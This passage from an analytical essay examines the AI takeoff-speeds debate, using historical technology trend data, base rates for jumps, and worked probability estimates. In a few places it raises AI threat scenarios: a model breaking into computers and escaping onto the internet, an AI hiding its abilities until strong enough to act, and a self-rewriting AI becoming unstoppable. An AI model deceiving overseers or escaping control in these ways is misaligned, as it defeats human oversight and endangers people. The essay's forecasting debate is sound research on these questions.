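| World output | None visible | Yes, perhaps in separate phases | More people having ideas, or new kinds of economy |
| Yarn per spinner | Probably, about threefold | Yes | New machines, then decades of improvement |
| Coal per horsepower-hour | 20 to 90 years | Unclear | Watt's condenser and more accurate boring |
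| Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 years | Yes, doubling time fell from 500 years to 18 months | Energy gap between chemical and nuclear fuels |
| Cost of explosive energy | None clear | Unclear | Early atomic bombs were expensive |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 140 years | Yes, but briefly at ordinary pressure | New class of materials |
| Speed of people crossing the Atlantic | 351 years | Yes | Aircraft gained speed for 16 years before they had the range |
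| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years | Unclear | Electrical signals replaced ships |
| Size of the largest ship | About 400 years, or 11 on a hyperbola | Yes, among warships | One designer's ambition |
| Land speed | None against a single line | Yes, about ninetyfold | Jet engines |
| Book production | None robust | Yes, doubling time fell from 104 to 43 years | Printing press |
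| Telecommunications (bandwidth times distance) | None of ten years | Yes, doubling time fell from 6 to 2 years | Optical fibre |
| Chess programs' rating | None of ten years | No | Steady work on programs and faster computers |
| Epoch's AI index | None clear | Yes, from about 8 to 15 points a year | Reasoning models, at least in part |

The doubling times for telecommunications come from Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), a set of generalisations by a researcher on the AI Impacts survey. He adds that a single accelerating curve can also fit the whole record.

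Changes in growth rate are more common here than jumps. Eight of the sixteen metrics have no clear jump, but six of those eight grew at different rates at different times. Only the chess rating clearly grew at one rate throughout. These cases alone give some reason to doubt that AI will jump on a given metric, but very little reason to expect its growth rate to stay the same.

Many of the jumps happened when a new kind of technology or material took a record that older kinds had held. By a rough count, this is true of five of the ten events behind the survey's large robust jumps: the first Atlantic cable, the non-stop flight, the missile, the atomic bomb and the new superconductor. But a newcomer doesn't have to cause a jump. As Grace points out, it can start out behind, improve faster than the older kind and overtake it, so that the overall record starts rising faster but doesn't jump. A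 jump requires something that keeps the newcomer out of the record until it is far ahead, such as the range an aircraft needs to cross an ocean.

### A smooth line found afterwards

Yudkowsky accepts that smooth lines exist, but he objects that people can usually find one to fit any upheaval afterwards, once they know what to plot. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. A minor journal reports progress on some benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and all of society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Both increases are the same size on a logarithmic axis, and the whole rise from 0.1 to 200 takes just under seven years.

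Language models gave the two sides a real example. These models predict text, and researchers can score their predictions on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English writing. If a model gave probability $p_i$ to the word that actually came next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ words is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

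Matthew Barnett, who joined the debate in the comments, plotted the best Penn Treebank scores over time. OpenAI's GPT-3, whose abilities had surprised many people in 2020, was the last point on his graph. Barnett thought it was one or two years ahead of ordinary progress, a lead he did not find very impressive.

Gwern replied that nobody could tell from the score which abilities would appear. A small improvement in prediction had separated a nearly useless model from a useful one, and the scores had given no advance sign of where that change would happen. He asked at what score a model would be able to break into computers and escape onto the internet. Extending the trend line of Penn Treebank scores would not answer that question.

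A model's score can improve smoothly while its ability to complete a task changes abruptly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the task about 1 per cent of the time, since $0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$. At 98 per cent accuracy per step, it succeeds about 67 per cent of the time. Developers would see the success rate climb gradually if they made many models between these two, but they would see it jump if they went straight from one to the other. One participant in the discussion thought GPT-3's ability at arithmetic had jumped in this way because developers had increased the size of their models in large steps.

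Barnett found it a little suspicious that the things said to jump were so often hard to measure. He pointed to a study of a Google chatbot in which perplexity had an almost linear relationship with people's ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were. He allowed that there were exceptions, possibly including arithmetic, but expected them to be rarer than smooth relationships. That seems a reasonable guess about most abilities, but it isn't very reassuring about dangerous ones, which might be among the exceptions.

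Gwern also disputed what a continuing trend means. He described progress as a stack of S-shaped curves, one for each method, which start slowly, rise fast and flatten out. The total keeps rising only if somebody finds the next method in time. In Go, programs built purely on the older search methods had stalled, and in 2021 they still could not approach the best humans. AlphaGo could therefore fit a straight line through earlier ratings and still be a discovery that the trend needed to continue. Alexander accepted this but thought Christiano's main claim still held, because progress that depends on new discoveries can be gradual.

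### Christiano's offer to forecast any measure

Yudkowsky compared the gradualist argument to a shell game, in which people point to a smooth line on one measure and then expect another to be smooth too. Christiano replied that he was also willing to forecast measures people care about, including AI revenue, the jobs AI does and its scores on any existing benchmark. He said Yudkowsky could name other measures if these were the wrong ones, but that he would doubt Yudkowsky had a real objection if he could name none.

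This is a good answer to the charge of choosing a metric afterwards, because the opponent chooses the metric in advance. It is a weaker answer to Gwern, because a correct forecast of AI revenue in 2030 would not give the date of the first model that can design a new weapon, and nobody has a record of past performance from which to extrapolate that date.

Yudkowsky also has reasons to think that public measures would miss the early stages. Regulators can keep imperfect products off the market, and he has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. An AI that intended harm might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. In both cases, the technology would leave its old growth path before output did. The historical curves can't confirm these predictions about regulation and deception.

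Some jumps in economic measures mean very little. Every product goes from no revenue to some revenue on the day of its first sale, which is an infinite percentage increase. Barnett thought such jumps did not distinguish AI from other products, most of which then grow gradually. Another participant replied that the start of a trend is often the most informative part, and that no one could have used the Penn Treebank line to predict when language models would become good enough to sell.

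### Claims that no history could refute

One reader of the debate stated the gradualist thesis in its weakest form, that every innovation continues an earlier trend on some metric over some period. The reader agreed that this was true but called it worthless, because no possible history could contradict it. Even an AI that rewrote itself overnight from harmless to unstoppable would fit this claim, since each version would be only a little better than the last and a chart of the versions would show no jump.

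The opposite claim, that some metric jumped, is nearly as safe. In the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere's review of 50 technologies, one reader argued that a jump on any strategically important measure of AI would matter, even if the usual scores showed none. That is true, but with enough measures somebody will find one. Suppose a technology has ten independent metrics, each with a 32 per cent chance of a large robust jump, as in the AI Impacts survey. The chance that at least one of them jumps is

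$$1 - 0.68^{10} \approx 0.98,$$

and the chance that at least one doesn't is almost exactly 1. Real metrics overlap, so the true figures would be less extreme, but both sides could usually find a chart to support them. Nuclear weapons have already supplied one for each, a jump in power per kilogram and no clear jump in cost.

People can avoid this only by naming the metric and the test before they see the data. Christiano's doubling test does this, but the British GDP chart doesn't serve as such a test for him, because Alexander chose it long after everyone knew how the Industrial Revolution had turned out.

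### Does effort make progress smooth?

Christiano limits his claim to measures that people are working hard to improve. He developed this idea partly to deal with human evolution, an awkward case for him. The steps from monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Alexander offers a comparison he admits is forced: the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are about the same share of animal evolution as one year is of AI research.

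Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. He argues more broadly that "Evolution changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing", but can change very fast on others. Alexander compares the chimpanzees' unused potential to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would not have gone years without a sales department.

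*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on this exchange, asks whether AI developers will pursue every simple but powerful improvement. A comment on the essay replies that developers' goals matter more than their skill, because even developers as clumsy as evolution would produce gradual progress in usefulness if they kept judging their systems by how useful they were.

Human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and turned out to be general enough to build nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky agrees that the path should look somewhat different when developers aim at generality directly. But he sees no reason to conclude that the world will first get an AI with nearly all of a human's depth but a tenth of the practical effect.

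Effort could smooth progress by shortening the time between an improvement becoming possible and somebody making it. Suppose the height that guns could reach had long risen by 1 per cent a year, then began to rise by 5 per cent a year, but nobody built a gun for height for the next 30 years. The first gun to use the new possibilities would reach about 4.3 times as high as the last record, which is about 147 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts would subtract the 30 years that had passed and record a jump of about 117 years. If somebody had built such a gun every year, the record would have risen by 5 per cent a year instead. The Paris Gun may be an example, if Grace is right that it had been feasible for some time.

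At first sight the survey supports Christiano. Eleven of its 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had a large jump, and none of its 6 trends in product performance did. If the two groups were really alike, with the eleven jumping trends falling at random among the 22, the chance that all six performance trends would escape is

$$\binom{11}{6}\bigg/\binom{22}{6} = \frac{462}{74{,}613} \approx 0.006.$$

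The four trends in structure height overlap heavily, and counting them as one raises the chance to only about 0.017, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Biased selection is a much better one, since jumps in visible things are easier to spot. Only three of Grace's trends were meant to measure overall value, including cost. None jumped, but their data were so poor that she might have missed a jump.

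The larger difficulty is that AI Impacts sorted metrics by how close they came to the purpose of the work, and did not measure how hard people were trying to improve them. Effort is also hard to define after the fact. According to one critic of Sempere's list, copying manuscripts took the equivalent of about 25,000 people working full time when printing arrived, but presumably very little of that work went into finding a better way to copy. He therefore thought printing could be a jump without contradicting Christiano.

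That reading is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for any jump, and Christiano has already given it for AlphaGo. If he took every jump as a sign that too few people had been trying, no jump could count as evidence against his view. To test the claim, someone would have to measure spending and staff first, and then check whether the well-funded trends were smoother.

A sudden burst of spending could cause a jump, as the Manhattan Project partly did. A commenter on Sempere's review estimated that a secret American AI project on the same scale, if it had been running for five years, would have cost about $1 trillion, roughly ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. Computing for AI was then growing so fast that such an increase amounted to slightly less than four years' progress. AI Impacts would not have counted this as a jump, although rival companies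 and governments surely would have seen it as one.

### Turning the survey's rates into a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely a large robust jump is on some AI metric over the next 20 years. AI Impacts gives several rates, and each leads to a different answer. If the chance in any one year is $r$, the chance over 20 years is

$$1-(1-r)^{20},$$

which is about 2 per cent for the survey's average of 0.1 per cent a year. The other rates need an extra assumption before they can serve as forecasts.

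| Rate in the survey | Extra assumption | Forecast, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 per cent a year, pooling all years | None | 0.4 |
| 0.1 per cent a year, averaged over trends | None | 2 |
| 14 per cent of progress | AI passes the level of interest within 20 years | 14, for that level |
| 1.4 per cent of new data points | One new data point a year | 25 |
| 32 per cent of trends | The 20 years count as a whole trend | 32 |

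The three best-known rates give forecasts of 2, 14 and 32 per cent, a 16-fold range, although all three are based on the same 14 jumps. A jump takes almost no time but accounts for much of a trend's progress, so the yearly rate of jumps is low while their share of progress is high. If a trend lasts a thousand years and half its progress comes in one jump, the chance of a jump in any given year is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that the trend passed any given level in a jump is 50 per cent.

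The 32 per cent figure is the hardest to use, because it isn't tied to a fixed period. If the typical trend covered 200 years and the risk was the same each year, the chance of a jump in any 20 years would be $1 - 0.68^{20/200}$, or about 4 per cent. Quoting 32 per cent for the next two decades of AI assumes that they will contain as many opportunities for a jump as the whole recorded history of an older technology. That assumption isn't absurd for a field that moves as fast as AI, but the survey can't support it.

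The share of progress is the most relevant measure for the takeoff debate, because Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how AI will pass a particular level of ability. A forecaster who thought AI had an even chance of passing that level within 20 years would put the chance that it does so in a jump at about 7 per cent. Even this figure is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts looked for trends that might jump.

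All of these rates are for jumps of at least a century of progress, which would be extremely large on most AI metrics. In AI, a jump of two or three years could matter a great deal. The survey recorded no jumps under ten years, so it doesn't provide a base rate for the event that most people in the debate are worried about.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere estimates, rounding up, that an ordinary technology has a 10 per cent chance of ever having a large robust jump. For technologies that do have one, he puts the chance at about 1 per cent a year, because the big jumps he found after 1750 came an average of 88 years after the technology, or the Industrial Revolution, began. Together, these figures give a chance of just under 2 per cent over 20 years. For AI, he raises them to 30 per cent and 2 per cent a year, which gives about 10 per cent over 20 years. He says he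 did not make this adjustment in a principled way, so the fivefold increase is mostly a judgment about AI.

A critic accepted Sempere's estimate that 24 per cent of technologies have a big jump at some point, but thought it compatible with a chance of 5 per cent or less that AI will jump just as it reaches human level, since a jump could come at other points in the field's history. Alexander makes a similar point with the example of a traveller on a gently sloping plateau. A traveller who has passed three cliffs in the last thousand miles would still need a good deal of evidence to expect the largest one yet in the next mile.

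### Which past cases resemble AI?

A base rate depends on which cases are chosen. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls trading rival comparisons "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky prefers Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and the step from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano prefers the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess programs, computers and ships, though ships are an odd choice for an argument for gradual progress because the *Great Eastern* was a sudden jump in size. Alexander parodies such comparisons by suggesting that AI might be slow because its metal case makes it resemble a turtle.

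Even within the AI Impacts survey, the starting estimate for how often AI makes large jumps depends on which trends one thinks it resembles. The survey found 11 large jumps in 16 trends for product features and none in 6 trends for overall performance. Neither of its two AI trends had a jump of even ten years, but if half of all AI trends had such jumps, a sample of two would still include none of those trends one time in four.

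Korzekwa instead looks for a typical sequence of events. His first pattern is that the initial version of a new technology is nearly always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save the first patient. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser partly because his rivals were attempting more practical designs, which were harder to get working.

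The second pattern is that progress then speeds up. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled the speed twice in less than 40. The maximum brightness of artificial light doubled about every ten years before 1945 and, on average, every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser in 1960.

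Korzekwa also finds that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before a famous one, which often shrinks or removes the supposed jump. Two other processes for fixing nitrogen appeared in the decade or so before the Haber process. He concedes that this pattern may only reflect the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and 1950. Finally, experts tend to disagree about what will work until somebody demonstrates it. The team behind the first Atlantic cable argued about how signals travel through a very long wire, and their confusion helped destroy the cable.

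He puts the chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong at about 50 per cent. If the patterns were independent and equally reliable, each would have about an 84 per cent chance of being mostly right. Most of his examples were first suggested as possible jumps, so they are not a fair sample. He also names exceptions to the patterns. Computer hardware improved at a steady rate through several changes of technology. The first nuclear weapon was already devastating, because the Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and with very little material.

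If the patterns hold for AI, they support Christiano's premise that somebody usually builds a worse version first. They weaken his other premise, that the worse version changes the world in a smaller way before the better one arrives, because early versions often have almost no practical value. An early version gives a warning, but experts may disagree about it, and the time left afterwards can be short. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the first laser. Korzekwa adds that a government spending billions could skip the weak early versions, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

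Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, objects to explanations of technology that leave out the choices of inventors and entrepreneurs. His target is the theory of the adjacent possible, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman first proposed for living things. Kauffman, the economist Roger Koppl and others later applied it to technology, where people make new goods by combining existing ones. If there are $M_t$ kinds of goods in year $t$, then

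$$M_t = M_{t-1} + P\sum_i \alpha_i\binom{M_{t-1}}{i},$$

where the last factor counts the ways to choose $i$ existing goods, $\alpha_i$ is the share of those combinations that are plausible, and $P$ is the chance that a plausible one produces something valuable.

If goods combine only in pairs, 10 goods allow 45 combinations, 100 allow 4,950 and 1,000 allow 499,500. If one combination in 10,000 yields a new good each year, the number of goods grows by about 0.05 per cent a year when there are 10 goods, 0.5 per cent when there are 100 and 5 per cent when there are 1,000. This is hyperbolic growth, which looks flat for a long time and then becomes extremely fast. Koppl and his co-authors conclude that the Industrial Revolution was inevitable.

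Diamond replies that they chose unrealistic constants to get the right shape, and that a curve that would have come out the same whatever anyone did can't explain why industry took off first in England. He thinks the chance of finding something valuable depends on laws, patents, funding, and the courage and persistence of particular people. He names George Stephenson, Josiah Wedgwood, Wilbur Wright and Steve Jobs among those who went beyond what was adjacent. He also thinks the most important benefit of growth is entirely new goods, such as antibiotics and electric light, which GDP charts represent badly.

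His criticism of the equation is fair, and it applies to any model adjusted to fit a known curve. His case for leaps is harder to weigh against the AI Impacts survey, because by a leap he means an idea or venture that others would not have attempted, which may or may not appear as a jump on a metric. Wilbur Wright helped build the first powered aeroplane, but airspeed records show no jump until 1956. Lists of successful entrepreneurs also leave out the equally bold ones who failed.

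Individuals may affect when a jump happens more than how large it is. Grace suggests that Cyrus Field's persistence could have brought the Atlantic telegraph forward by years without much changing the size of the jump.
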